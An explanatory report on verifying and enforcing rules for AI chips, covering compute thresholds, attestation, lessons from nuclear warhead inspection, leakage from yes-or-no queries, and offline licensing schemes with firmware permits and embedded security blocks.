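# Checking AI chips for rule compliance without exposing the developer's model or workload

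## What a verifier must learn and what a developer must hide

AI chips are processors designed for machine learning arithmetic, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Companies install thousands of them in data centres to train AI models and then run the models for customers. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. They start as random values, and training repeatedly adjusts them using a large body of data until the model performs well. The amount of computation this takes is the model's training compute, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's workload is whatever computation it is running, such as a training run, the serving of a finished model or a weather simulation.

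Governments that want to regulate AI have taken an interest in chips because anyone can copy data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI, whereas a chip is a physical object that comes from one of a few companies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, so rules aimed at them would affect few other chips.

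The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report any model above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that these rules and the UK's voluntary arrangement all rely on figures that developers report about themselves. None of the three governments has an independent technical way to check those figures. The paper sorts the many proposals for such checks into twenty governance mechanisms, meaning hardware, firmware or software that checks or enforces a rule on an AI chip. In mechanisms meant for verification, a chip user (the prover) makes a claim about its computing, and another party (the verifier) has to decide whether to believe it.

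### The rules, and the facts they turn on

The rules under discussion cover five things: where a chip is, who may own it, how much compute goes into training a model, how large a cluster may be, and safety testing. Export controls depend on the first two, and a chip is hard to track once it has left the country. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Compute rules cap the total used to train a model, or require a report above some level. Limits on cluster size also restrict training, because a leading model takes thousands of chips that exchange data at high speed, and a chip that can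 reach only a few others at that speed is of little use. Safety rules require tests, perhaps at regular intervals during training, and a halt if the model shows a capability above some agreed level.

Each rule turns on a narrow fact, and a careless check of that fact would disclose a good deal more.

| Rule | What the verifier needs to establish | What a careless check would also disclose |
|---|---|---|
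| Location | The chip is in a permitted country | The site of the data centre; when chips move |
| Permitted owner | The declared buyer still holds the chip | The size of the fleet; customer lists |
| Total training compute | No model took more than the limit | The exact size and dates of every run |
| Cluster size | No more than the permitted number of chips work together | The layout of the network |
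| Safety tests | This model took this test, with this result | Weights and architecture; the test questions |

### The developer's secrets

A developer guards its weights most closely, because anyone who copies them has the model without the expense of training it. The training data may contain personal information about users. A competitor could avoid much trial and error by learning the code, the architecture (how the parts of the network fit together) and the training methods. Even the size and timing of training runs are sensitive, because a rival can use them to infer how much the developer is spending and roughly when to expect its next model.

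How much each secret matters depends on who the verifier is. A regulator may use compliance data for other purposes or have it stolen, and O'Gara and colleagues include trade secrets and harmful surveillance among the concerns a design must address. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats personal, commercial and national-security information as sensitive, and recommends that any measure involving it be narrow from the start. The stakes are higher between rival states. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness needed to prove compliance makes a state less secure, or leads it to believe that it is. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), warns that disclosure might also speed the transfer of technology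 between competitors and so intensify the race a treaty was meant to ease.

The chipmaker and the cloud host are less obvious adversaries. O'Gara and colleagues note that a chip company might profit from watching its customers, some of whom have bought cheap gaming chips in bulk and linked them together for AI training, in breach of the terms of service. According to Ansari, the records that cloud providers keep for billing and maintenance cover chip-hours, chip types, network layout, power draw and bandwidth. The host therefore already knows the size and timing of a renting developer's runs, so a check that reveals these to the host discloses nothing new. The same check would disclose new information about a developer that has its own data centre.

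The verifier will also want to keep its safety test questions secret from the developer. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them, or badly if they test for dangerous skills.

### Verifying and enforcing

Verification establishes whether a prover kept a rule, while enforcement makes breaking the rule impossible or at least difficult. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) distinguishes "verification", where the user of a chip makes claims that another party can check, from "operating licenses", which stop a chip that lacks a valid permit. Ansari adds monitoring, which gathers information such as power readings without relying on the user's claims.

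Petrie and colleagues see two advantages in enforcing rules on the chip itself. This prevents violations instead of finding and punishing them afterwards, which matters with terrorists who do not fear punishment and states strong enough to resist it. It may also be more private, because a chip that blocks a forbidden training run does not need to report it to anyone. But it also lets whoever writes the rules easily control what every owner does with the hardware, and states may regard that as an attack on their sovereignty. As a compromise, they suggest binding commitments, in which owners lock their own chips into a set of rules for a fixed period, cannot undo this during that period, and can show others that they have done so.

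The same check can run on the device or elsewhere, and the choice affects how much data the verifier receives. A chip can measure how long a signal takes to reach a known server and report only that it is in a permitted area, or the server can take the measurement and keep the result. Both verify location, but the second gives the verifier the raw data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) similarly argues that a scheme releasing data only when the chip owner chooses to prove something gives a regulator much less power than one with remote monitoring or control.

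In David "davidad" Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEG, a rule-checking processor sealed in one enclosure with the AI chip, everything would stay on the device. It would apply agreed rules by itself, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that this is probably out of reach for early versions because a chip cannot observe malicious intent, many notions of a "safe" model are too vague for an automatic check, and nobody could justify complete trust in an untried device. Early devices would probably need occasional physical inspection, and inspectors need a register of owners and locations. Some information will therefore leave the site, and designs differ in how much.

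### Why a verifier might believe a chip

When a data centre sends a signed message with a claim about one of its chips, the verifier needs to know which chip the message came from, what code produced it, and whether it is new.

The manufacturer first stores a secret key in a protected part of the chip, called the root of trust, and publishes a matching public key. The chip can then sign messages that anyone can check and that nobody can forge without extracting the secret key. The chip's other security claims all depend on this key. Secure boot accepts only firmware, the chip's low-level code, that carries an approved signature. Rollback protection refuses older versions, so an owner can't reinstall one with a known flaw. With these protections, the chip can produce an attestation, which is a statement about its identity, its firmware or the software it is running, signed with its own key.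 The verifier sends a nonce, a number used only once, which the chip must include in its signed reply so that an old reply can't be reused.

A verifier can use a hash commitment to check records of past work. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same fingerprint. If a developer gives the verifier the fingerprint of its training records today, it can show the records next year and the verifier can confirm that they have not changed. The commitment does not prove that the records were accurate in the first place.

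Confidential computing runs code in a hardware-isolated area that the machine's owner cannot read. That area can attest to what it is running, so a verifier can trust the result without seeing the data.

The weak point is physical security. CNAS cautions that commercial versions of these technologies are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and in compliance checking the party under suspicion owns the building where the chips are kept. A tamper-evident device shows afterwards that someone opened it, while a tamper-responsive device erases its keys or disables the chip when opened. Ansari considers tamper evidence the right standard, by analogy with nuclear safeguards, where inspectors rely on detecting interference. A computation can also leak through side channels, which are unintended sources of information such as power draw or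 timing, even when every message is encrypted.

Offline licensing stops a chip that has not received a fresh signed permit, and it works without a live network connection. A fixed set is a group of chips that can exchange data at full speed only with each other. In a flexHEG, an auditable guarantee processor monitors the AI chip and issues receipts, which are signed records of what data the chip processed, how it processed the data, and how much computing it used. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

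### The precedent of warhead inspection

Arms-control specialists have worked on a very similar problem for decades. A country that agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads has to show that the warheads it takes apart are real, but the radiation measurements that would confirm this also reveal how the weapons are made. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (Macdonald and Kemp, 2018), any solution must accept genuine warheads, reject hoaxes and keep the design secret. Similarly, a check on training runs must accept compliant developers, reject non-compliant ones and keep their models and workloads secret.

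The classic answer is the information barrier. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) defines it as technology and procedures that keep classified information from the inspector while still giving assurance that the host's declaration is accurate. A detector inside a closed system measures the object, a computer compares the reading with a threshold both sides agreed on beforehand, and a green or red light outside shows the result. In the Trilateral Initiative, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency settled on three attributes to check: plutonium is present, its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, and its mass, which the inspector never sees, exceeds an agreed figure.

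*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) explains why the barrier is not enough. A barrier that hides everything from the inspector also hides any evidence that the green light is correct. The host has to be sure that the equipment does not leak information, which is called certification. The inspector has to be sure that its results are correct, which is called authentication. Each side would like to be the last to examine the equipment in private, but only one can be. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), inspectors who brought their own detectors under the New START treaty had to send the equipment 30 days ahead. The host could partly disassemble it for eight hours with the inspector present, and kept it in its own facility between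 uses. Certification therefore gave the host a good opportunity to tamper with the equipment.

MacArthur and colleagues propose a way round this. Both sides develop the system together, and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspector then randomly picks one copy for the inspection and at least one more to take home, where the inspector's own experts can test it however they like. Both sides test the copy chosen for the inspection together before using it. Suppose there are ten copies, the inspector takes one home, and the examination there can detect any doctoring. A host that doctors all ten is certain to be caught. Its best chance of cheating undetected comes from doctoring five. The probability that the inspection uses a doctored copy while the inspector takes home a clean one is then 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 per cent, and the host runs a 50 per cent risk of exposure. The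 host has certified every copy, including the one used beside its warhead.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on compute-intensive AI through its chips are mostly ones that nuclear arms control handled successfully. This somewhat overstates the success with warheads themselves. Macdonald and Kemp report that fear of leaks has kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years, and New START permitted only simple neutron counts, mainly to confirm that nuclear material was absent. Vavrek and colleagues still call authentication an open problem. Nuclear arms control therefore offers a careful statement of the problem and some well-designed procedures, but little experience of using them on the most secret objects.

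AI chips also break one of the procedures' main rules. MacArthur and colleagues insist that neither party may put a "black box" into the system, meaning any element that the other does not fully understand. A leading AI chip is a black box to nearly everyone. Harack and colleagues note that its design and production are closely guarded secrets, and that after manufacture nobody can verify its whole structure without destroying it. They are therefore doubtful about new mechanisms on the chip and prefer simple, single-purpose devices elsewhere in the data centre, which the two sides could build together using older manufacturing technology. Random selection might help with the chips as well, since inspectors could destroy a sample to check it, but this would not reveal a later change to a particular chip.

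Verifiers are also limited by what they can measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) stresses that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, and that no comparable method can detect an AI system's harmful outcomes in advance. This counts against treaties that would certify a model as safe. Chip location, cluster size and amount of compute are much closer to what nuclear inspectors measure, such as neutron counts.

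### A developer with 10,000 chips

Suppose a developer owns 10,000 data-centre chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 and claims that none of its models took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. If each chip performs 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, the fleet performs 4×10^18 FLOP per second and would take 2.5×10^7 seconds, or about 290 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP.

For the first 290 days, the verifier can accept the claim knowing only the number of chips and the time elapsed, and needs no information about any model. This holds only if the developer had no other chips, did not start from weights trained elsewhere, and could not run its chips faster than assumed. At 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, the same total would take 116 days. After a full year, the fleet could have performed 1.26×10^26 FLOP, enough for a forbidden run, so the verifier must also learn how the work was divided.

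The claim is harder to verify because it is negative, and a record of one permitted run does not rule out another that went unrecorded. Petrie and colleagues describe an approach called compute accounting, in which the developer accounts for all the workloads in its data centres, shows that none of them contributed to a forbidden run, and shows that together they add up to the fleet's full capacity. In raw form, this account would contain nearly everything the developer wants to hide. Suppose the developer's largest model took 6×10^25 FLOP, equal to 174 days of the whole fleet's capacity. The verifier needs to know that the model took less than 10^26 FLOP, and the developer wants it to learn nothing more.

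### What yes-or-no answers give away

A single yes-or-no answer nearly meets both demands, but a verifier that may choose a new threshold after each answer can narrow down the figure. If it knows the figure lies between 10^25 and 10^27, it can pick each threshold to halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale.

| Question | Threshold (FLOP) | Is the model below it? | Range that remains (FLOP) |
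|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00×10^26 | Yes | 1.00×10^25 to 1.00×10^26 |
| 2 | 3.16×10^25 | No | 3.16×10^25 to 1.00×10^26 |
| 3 | 5.62×10^25 | No | 5.62×10^25 to 1.00×10^26 |
| 4 | 7.50×10^25 | Yes | 5.62×10^25 to 7.50×10^25 |
| 5 | 6.49×10^25 | Yes | 5.62×10^25 to 6.49×10^25 |
| 6 | 6.04×10^25 | Yes | 5.62×10^25 to 6.04×10^25 |
| 7 | 5.83×10^25 | No | 5.83×10^25 to 6.04×10^25 |

The original range spans two orders of magnitude, and each answer halves it on a logarithmic scale. After seven answers, 2/128 of an order of magnitude remains. Since 10^(2/128) is about 1.037, seven answers determine the secret to within about 4 per cent.

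Macdonald and Kemp give a general measure of such losses. If Θ is the secret property and X the output that the inspector sees, the inspector's expected learning is

I(Θ; X) + D(p_true(X) ‖ p_0(X)).

The first term, the mutual information, depends only on the protocol and the secret, and cannot exceed one bit for a yes-or-no answer. The second term measures how far the verifier's expectations p_0 were from the true distribution of results. It has no general upper limit, since the verifier learns more from a surprising answer than from an expected one. The owner can calculate the first term without guessing what the verifier already believes, and can treat it as a lower bound on the leak. Macdonald and Kemp also find that the verifier learns less from each repeated measurement of one object, unless the results are independent. Halving the range gives independent results if the verifier considers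 every part of the logarithmic range equally likely. Each answer is then equally likely to be yes or no, and reveals a full bit.

The developer reveals so much because the verifier can choose each threshold after seeing the earlier answers. *Private Sequential Learning* (2018) studies the same guessing game, though it is concerned with the questioner's privacy, and observes that adapting the questions in this way reduces the number needed. If the verifier had to name its seven thresholds in advance and spaced them evenly on the logarithmic scale, they would divide the range into eight bands, and the developer would reveal its figure only to within a factor of about 1.8. A list fixed in advance would need 127 thresholds to match the adaptive game's precision of 4 per cent. With the single threshold of 10^26, the answer "below" leaves a factor of ten open.

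An agreement on compute should therefore settle the questions beforehand, as the warhead negotiators did, or else limit how many the verifier may ask. The checking device could hold the permitted thresholds in firmware that neither side can change alone. The agreement should set the timing of questions just as carefully. If the verifier may ask every month whether any model has passed 3×10^25 FLOP, the month in which the answer changes helps to date the run. Asking about a second threshold would also reveal how fast the run is going, and so roughly how many chips it uses. One answer a year for the whole fleet would hide most of this. However, the verifier could not follow up a suspicious answer with a more specific question unless the agreement provided for one.

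## Offline licensing: chips that run only with a valid permit

Offline licensing lets an authority limit a developer's computing without asking about any model. The authority signs permits that each allow one chip a certain amount of use, and the owner can carry a permit to the chip by any means, including a memory stick. CNAS and the research institute RAND each described the idea in general terms in January 2024. A few months later, Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out the simplest version he could, which a manufacturer might add to existing chips through a firmware update.

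### The firmware design, step by step

A permit in this design is a small file with three entries: the identity of the chip, a serial number, and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. (A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits.) The authority signs the file with its secret key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, and the manufacturer's signature on the firmware stops the owner from substituting another. The chip then goes through these steps:

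1. It starts up, and secure boot confirms that the manufacturer signed the firmware.
2. The firmware looks in local memory for an unused permit. It accepts a permit only if the file names this chip, has a higher serial number than any permit the chip has used before, allows a sensible amount of use and carries a valid signature.
3. If there is no such permit, the chip reports that it needs one and refuses to compute.
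4. If there is one, the firmware records the serial number in protected memory and adds the allowance to a meter. The chip then works normally on any task.
5. The meter counts down as the clock ticks. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 2.

Petrie's sample permit allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second. He chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they track time in use, which is easy to write into a regulation. If a chip has several clocks, the firmware can also compare them to detect tampering. A cycle count contains no information about what the chip did, which keeps the workload private but makes the count a crude measure of use.

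For any chips that lack protected memory for storing serial numbers, Petrie proposes a fallback based on a nonce. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a nonce. The owner sends the request to the authority, which signs a permit valid only for that request. The authority must therefore respond every time a chip restarts, and so it learns when each restart happens. With serial numbers, the owner can instead send a list of chip identities once and load several permits in advance.

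### Why the chip needs each protection

Petrie rates two protections as essential, one of which is secure boot combined with rollback protection. An owner could install firmware with the permit check removed if the chip lacked secure boot, or reinstall genuine firmware from before the check existed if it lacked rollback protection. Rollback protection uses a counter that can only go up, and the chip refuses any firmware version numbered below it. Old versions stay usable until someone raises the counter, so Petrie wants the manufacturer to raise it in the factory on new chips, and owners of older chips to raise it when they install the update and prove by attestation that they have done so. He also warns that a single flawed release would stay usable indefinitely on every chip whose counter had not moved past it.

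The other essential protection is memory that keeps its contents without power and that an attacker cannot easily alter. It holds the chip's identity and the serial number of the last permit. If chips could share an identity, one permit would run thousands of them. If the owner could restore the memory to an earlier state, they could erase the record of a used permit and use that permit again. Signing the record doesn't prevent this, because the earlier record also has a valid signature. Petrie prefers to store the record in fuses, tiny links that a chip can burn but never restore, like those that already hold the rollback counter. He guesses that a chip has only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare, which limits the number of permits it can use in its lifetime.

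He gives medium importance to three more features. Attestation can show the authority that a chip no longer runs insecure firmware and that its owner is using permits instead of saving them up. Several independent meters make the count harder to falsify, as long as a disagreement between them is penalized, for example by loss of the remaining allowance. Tamper evidence gives inspectors signs of interference to look for on unannounced visits.

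The remaining threat is physical attack, which Petrie concedes a firmware design cannot rule out. He argues that such attacks may need expensive equipment and may be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This is a good argument for a rule about training compute, because a developer that unlocked ten H100-class chips would need almost 800 years to reach 10^26 FLOP with them. A leaked signing key, or a flaw that owners could exploit in software on every chip at once, would be much more serious.

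### Could existing chips do this within a year?

Petrie claims that existing chips could potentially support offline licensing within a year if they have the essential protections. As evidence that they do, he cites Nvidia's product brief for a version of the H100, which lists secure boot and rollback protection. Rollback protection needs protected memory for its counter, so he infers that the H100 has this as well. He roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and something more robust would take six. He thinks offline licensing is probably simpler to implement than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the firmware doesn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another.

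The inference about memory is sound, but as Petrie notes, the product brief doesn't give the amount of free space. That amount limits how many permits a chip can use over its lifetime. Suppose each permit burns one fuse and lasts 29 days. A hundred spare fuses would then last about eight years on a chip that never lost power, and ten would last less than ten months. Switching a chip off wipes whatever remains of its current permit, so restarts would use up the fuses faster. A chip that restarted every week would burn through a hundred in under two years. The manufacturer could fall back on nonces, with the loss of convenience and privacy already described.

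The brief also leaves open whether the firmware can measure use and stop the chip in a way the owner can't bypass. Petrie says the defences depend on implementation details, and the chips' architecture is not public. The estimate of three to six months is therefore an informed guess by someone outside the company.

Chips already sold are a harder case, since their owners have to install the update. Petrie suggests that governments could compel them to, or make it a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty. These incentives would work on the developer with 10,000 chips, which wants to buy the next generation, but would do little to persuade someone holding smuggled chips, who has no warranty and good reason to keep the old firmware. So "within a year" is plausible for new chips and cooperative owners, but too optimistic for smuggled chips, which are the main concern of export controls.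 *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly predicts that firmware measures would reduce the number of smuggled chips that still function, but would not replace export controls.

Petrie presents the firmware version as a stopgap until manufacturers can build the check into the hardware, which he expected to take two to four years. Both versions could use the same permits and legal arrangements.

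### Thousands of switches on one chip

An attacker of the firmware design could concentrate on the boot check, the memory for serial numbers or the meter. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a chip with no single point of failure, in which thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, are scattered among the circuits that do the computing. Each block would perform a minor but indispensable task, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right, and would stop without a current permit.

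Every block has its own allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a 128-bit nonce from electrical noise, and the chip collects the nonces from all its blocks and sends them to the authority, probably through the owner. The authority signs a permit for each nonce. The block checks the permit's signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit and, if the signature is valid, adds the permitted amount to its allowance. Each operation uses one unit. When the allowance runs out, the block withholds its small contribution and the chip's results become useless.

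Nobody has to trust the parts of the chip that carry these messages, because a block will reject a permit that does not match its nonce. The block needs only the public key, so it stores no secret that an attacker could extract. Permits depend on nonces alone, so a repeated nonce would allow an old permit to work again. Petrie estimates this risk for a million chips with a thousand blocks each, where every block receives two permits a day for five years, for a total of 3.65×10^12 permits. (He prints a figure ten times as large, apparently by mistake, but the error does not affect his argument.) There are about 3.4×10^38 possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is around 10^-26.

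The blocks take up little space on the chip. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, and a whole block needs roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

The large number of blocks protects the chip. Petrie points out that an attacker normally has to succeed only once, but here has to get past every block without damaging the circuits around it. If an attacker gets past each block 99.9 per cent of the time and ruins the chip otherwise, the chance of getting past all 10,000 is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. An attacker who could leave some of the blocks disabled and still use the chip would have better odds, so auditors would have to confirm that no useful computation can avoid the blocks.

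This calculation also assumes that the blocks fail independently. An error in a design that they all share, or a weakness in the signature method, could open all of them together. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs on one chip:

- One replaces the random nonce with the block's own number and a counter, and needs about 2,000 one-time memory bits for daily permits over five years.
- Another uses secret keys that the block shares with the authority, in case quantum computers break today's public-key signatures.
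- A third avoids cryptography. The authority holds a copy of 10,000 secret bits stored in the block, and each permit must reproduce 50 of them that the block picks at random. After 100 permits an eavesdropper would know at most half the list and would have to guess about 25 bits, which takes around a year at one attempt per second.

Offline licensing can't be added to existing chips. Designing and manufacturing new hardware takes years, replacing the old stock takes longer, and the leading chip designers would have to cooperate. Faulty licensing circuitry could also stop a chip whose owner has done nothing wrong. Petrie expects ordinary design checks to control that risk, since modern chips already contain many components from outside suppliers that could fail in the same way.

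### Why renewal works where an "off" signal does not

A remote off switch works only if its signal reaches the chip, though it seems simpler than offline licensing because the authority would send a signal only when it had a reason to. Petrie observes that nobody can reliably send a signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, has no internet connection and sits behind physical shielding. An owner who expects the signal can unplug the network cable, and the chip will keep running.

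A chip that needs regular permit renewals stops when its current permit runs out. An owner therefore gains nothing by disconnecting it, and the authority can disable a stolen chip without finding it, by not renewing its permit. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver must keep holding to prevent the train from braking. The drawbacks are that a chip keeps running until its current permit expires, even if the authority wants to stop it sooner, and that honest owners depend on the authority to keep issuing permits.

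### Permits for 10,000 chips

Dividing the limit of 10^26 FLOP among the developer's 10,000 chips gives 10^22 FLOP per chip, or ten permits of 10^21 FLOP each. At 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, a chip uses up one permit in 2.5×10^6 seconds (about 29 days) and all ten in about 290 days.

The firmware meter counts cycles, so the authority has to convert each permit's FLOP limit into cycles. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, 29 days is 3.75×10^15 cycles. If the developer later reached 10^15 FLOP per second on each chip at the same clock speed, each permit would cover 2.5×10^21 FLOP, and ten permits per chip would allow the fleet 2.5×10^26. To set a firm limit, the authority must assume the highest rate the chip could reach. A permit for 10^21 FLOP would then run out in less than 12 days, after a developer with ordinary efficiency had done only 4×10^20 FLOP.

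The size of a permit also determines how quickly a refusal takes effect. These figures use the ordinary rate:

| Permit size (FLOP per chip) | How long it lasts | Permits per chip in five years | What the fleet can do with one permit each (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5×10^19 | 1 day | 1,826 | 3.5×10^23 |
| 10^20 | 2.9 days | 631 | 10^24 |
| 10^21 | 29 days | 63 | 10^25 |
| 10^22 | 290 days | 6 | 10^26 |

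Daily permits would let an authority halt the fleet almost at once, but an existing chip would probably run out of fuses. A developer with the largest permits could complete a forbidden run before the next renewal. Permits of about a month are a reasonable compromise for the firmware design.

The authority learns which chips the developer has and roughly how much they run, but nothing about weights, data or code. Its figure for total use is an upper bound, since a restart wastes part of a permit. How often the developer requests permits might show when the fleet is busy, but the developer could hide this by requesting the same number for every chip on fixed dates. That protection weakens if the authority also demands proof that chips have used their earlier permits, which Petrie suggests as a way to prevent stockpiling. If the manufacturer's servers deliver the permits, as he also suggests,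 the manufacturer sees the same traffic.

The embedded design raises a different concern, because data regularly leaves the chip. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip and acknowledges that this may worry operators of data centres with no outside connection. A chip with a thousand blocks and 16-byte nonces would send 16 kilobytes at each renewal. If 10,000 such chips renewed twice a day, they would send 320 megabytes daily, or 117 gigabytes a year, enough to hold a model of a hundred billion weights at one byte each. Encrypted data looks like random numbers, so the developer couldn't tell by inspecting the nonces whether a chip was hiding data in them. Monthly renewal would cut the flow to about 2 gigabytes a year. The blocks that use counters would remove the problem, because the developer can predict each of their nonces and check that nothing else is leaving.

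Because the meter does not record workloads, an authority also cannot check the developer's claim from permits alone. Suppose every chip uses its ten permits in 290 days. The developer may have trained one model with 10^26 FLOP, trained ten models with 10^25 FLOP each, or only served customers, and the permit count would be the same. An authority with no other information could enforce the limit only by refusing the eleventh permit, which would shut down even a law-abiding company after less than ten months.

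### Making renewal depend on evidence

A better arrangement is to grant the next permit only when separate evidence shows that the developer has kept the rules. Petrie already applies this to the chips themselves. They must attest that they have used their old permits, and the authority stops issuing permits for any chips that a random inspection finds missing. *Superintelligence Strategy* pairs licensing with periodic confirmation that nobody has tampered with the chip.

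The same method can enforce a rule about workloads. The agreement specifies what evidence the developer must produce before each renewal. A checker, which could be an on-site inspector, a sealed device or a program that verifies a cryptographic proof, examines this evidence. If the developer passes, the checker signs a statement that the developer met the condition, with no other details except the chips and period covered. The permit authority verifies the signature and issues the permits without handling any training records.

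The authority should set the threshold for renewal below the legal limit by the amount of computing that one round of permits allows. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and a round of permits, one per chip, allows the fleet another 10^25. If a check confirms that no model is above 9×10^25 FLOP, the developer cannot exceed the limit before the next renewal, even if it uses the entire fleet to extend its largest model. A developer whose largest model is at 6×10^25 FLOP passes, and the authority learns only that the model is below 9×10^25. The guarantee fails if the developer adds chips from outside the scheme, or if the permits are based on an underestimate of the chips' speed.

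Conditional renewal gives a developer a stronger reason to produce the evidence. A developer that refuses an ordinary audit may face a fine or a diplomatic complaint, but its chips keep working in the meantime. Under conditional renewal, they stop within a month unless it produces the evidence. The authority could also respond in proportion, because each permit in the firmware design names one chip. For example, it could renew permits for half the fleet during a dispute so that customers still get some service.

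Conditional renewal only determines what happens after the check and does not make the evidence more reliable. A developer that deceives the checker will still get its permits, and a checker that sees too much will still expose the developer's secrets, whether or not it shares them with the authority.

Petrie also mentions that future security blocks could accept permits valid only for particular weights or approved workloads. This would enforce the rule directly, but the blocks would have to recognise the workload and the authority would have to approve it beforehand, so more information about the developer's plans might leave the site.

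### Coercion, stolen keys and outages

An authority that can stop a developer's chips for breaking a compute limit can also threaten to stop them over a tariff or a political dispute. Foreign buyers have the most reason to fear this, and the concern is related to their fear of backdoors. A domestic company might also suspect that a regulator would favour its competitors.

The best protection against stolen keys and misuse by a single signer is to divide the power to sign permits. Petrie suggests that a permit might need signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them, such as two-thirds. If there are *n* signers and a permit needs *k* signatures, a thief must steal *k* keys to forge a permit, and *n* − *k* + 1 signers must refuse together to block one. With three signers and two required signatures, both numbers are two, so no signer can shut down the fleet alone and one stolen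 key is not enough to unlock it. Requiring all three signatures would make forgery harder but would give each signer a veto. Under the two-signature rule, if two rival states each held one key and a neutral body held the third, neither state could disable the other's chips without persuading the neutral body.

Requiring several signers helps only if they are independent. A determined government could make three of its own agencies act as one signer. Petrie would also keep chip manufacturers from deciding who gets a permit, because they have an interest in the outcome, though they could deliver permits that others have signed.

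Theft of the keys would do the most damage in the embedded design. Someone who obtained enough of them could issue unlimited permits, and the manufacturer could not replace the matching public keys because they are part of the circuit. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could replace the public keys with an update, but it would also have to protect the key it uses to sign the firmware. For the embedded design, Petrie recommends storing keys in dedicated secure hardware, dividing control of them among several parties, and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would affect only one batch. Losing the keys would be just as bad, since it would disable the chips permanently. He proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, but each backup would also need to be guarded.

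An outage could also stop honest developers. In the firmware design, the owner can keep reserve permits. Two per chip would keep the fleet running for about 58 days without contact. They would also let it perform another 2×10^25 FLOP after a refusal, so the threshold for renewal would have to fall from 9×10^25 to 7×10^25. Reserves are harder to arrange in the embedded design, where a permit is valid only for a block's current nonce and the allowance returns to zero when the power goes off. A power cut during a network failure would leave the whole fleet idle until new permits arrived. Petrie proposes making each permit last for days and planning emergency delivery routes, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device.

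A narrow scope would reduce the temptation to misuse permits. The agreement can list the only grounds for refusal, and the application can ask only for chip identities and the agreed evidence. The 2024 design also lets an authority ask for the owner's details, the location and the purpose of the computing, each of which could become a pretext for refusal. However, a narrow scope is a purely legal protection, because a chip without a permit stops whether or not the authority had good reason to refuse. The number and independence of the signers therefore matter more than the wording of the rules.

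### Foster's licensing plan

US Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, has been trying to write a licence check into law. He was a particle physicist and designed several computer chips before entering politics. In May 2025, Reuters reported that he was preparing a bill to track exported chips and to prevent them from booting without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, covers only the chips' location.

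On 12 November 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that Foster intended to go further. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), an account of that report, he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that requires a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) gives the same description. *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, from the Israeli news site ynet, instead describes a valid licence as a condition for the chip to run at all. A check that applied only when a chip joined a network might miss chips kept offline, which offline licensing is meant to cover.

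Foster also said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet the technical demands. Those conversations were about tracking location, so they do not show that Nvidia could deliver a licence check. By his account, the company also put nothing in writing.

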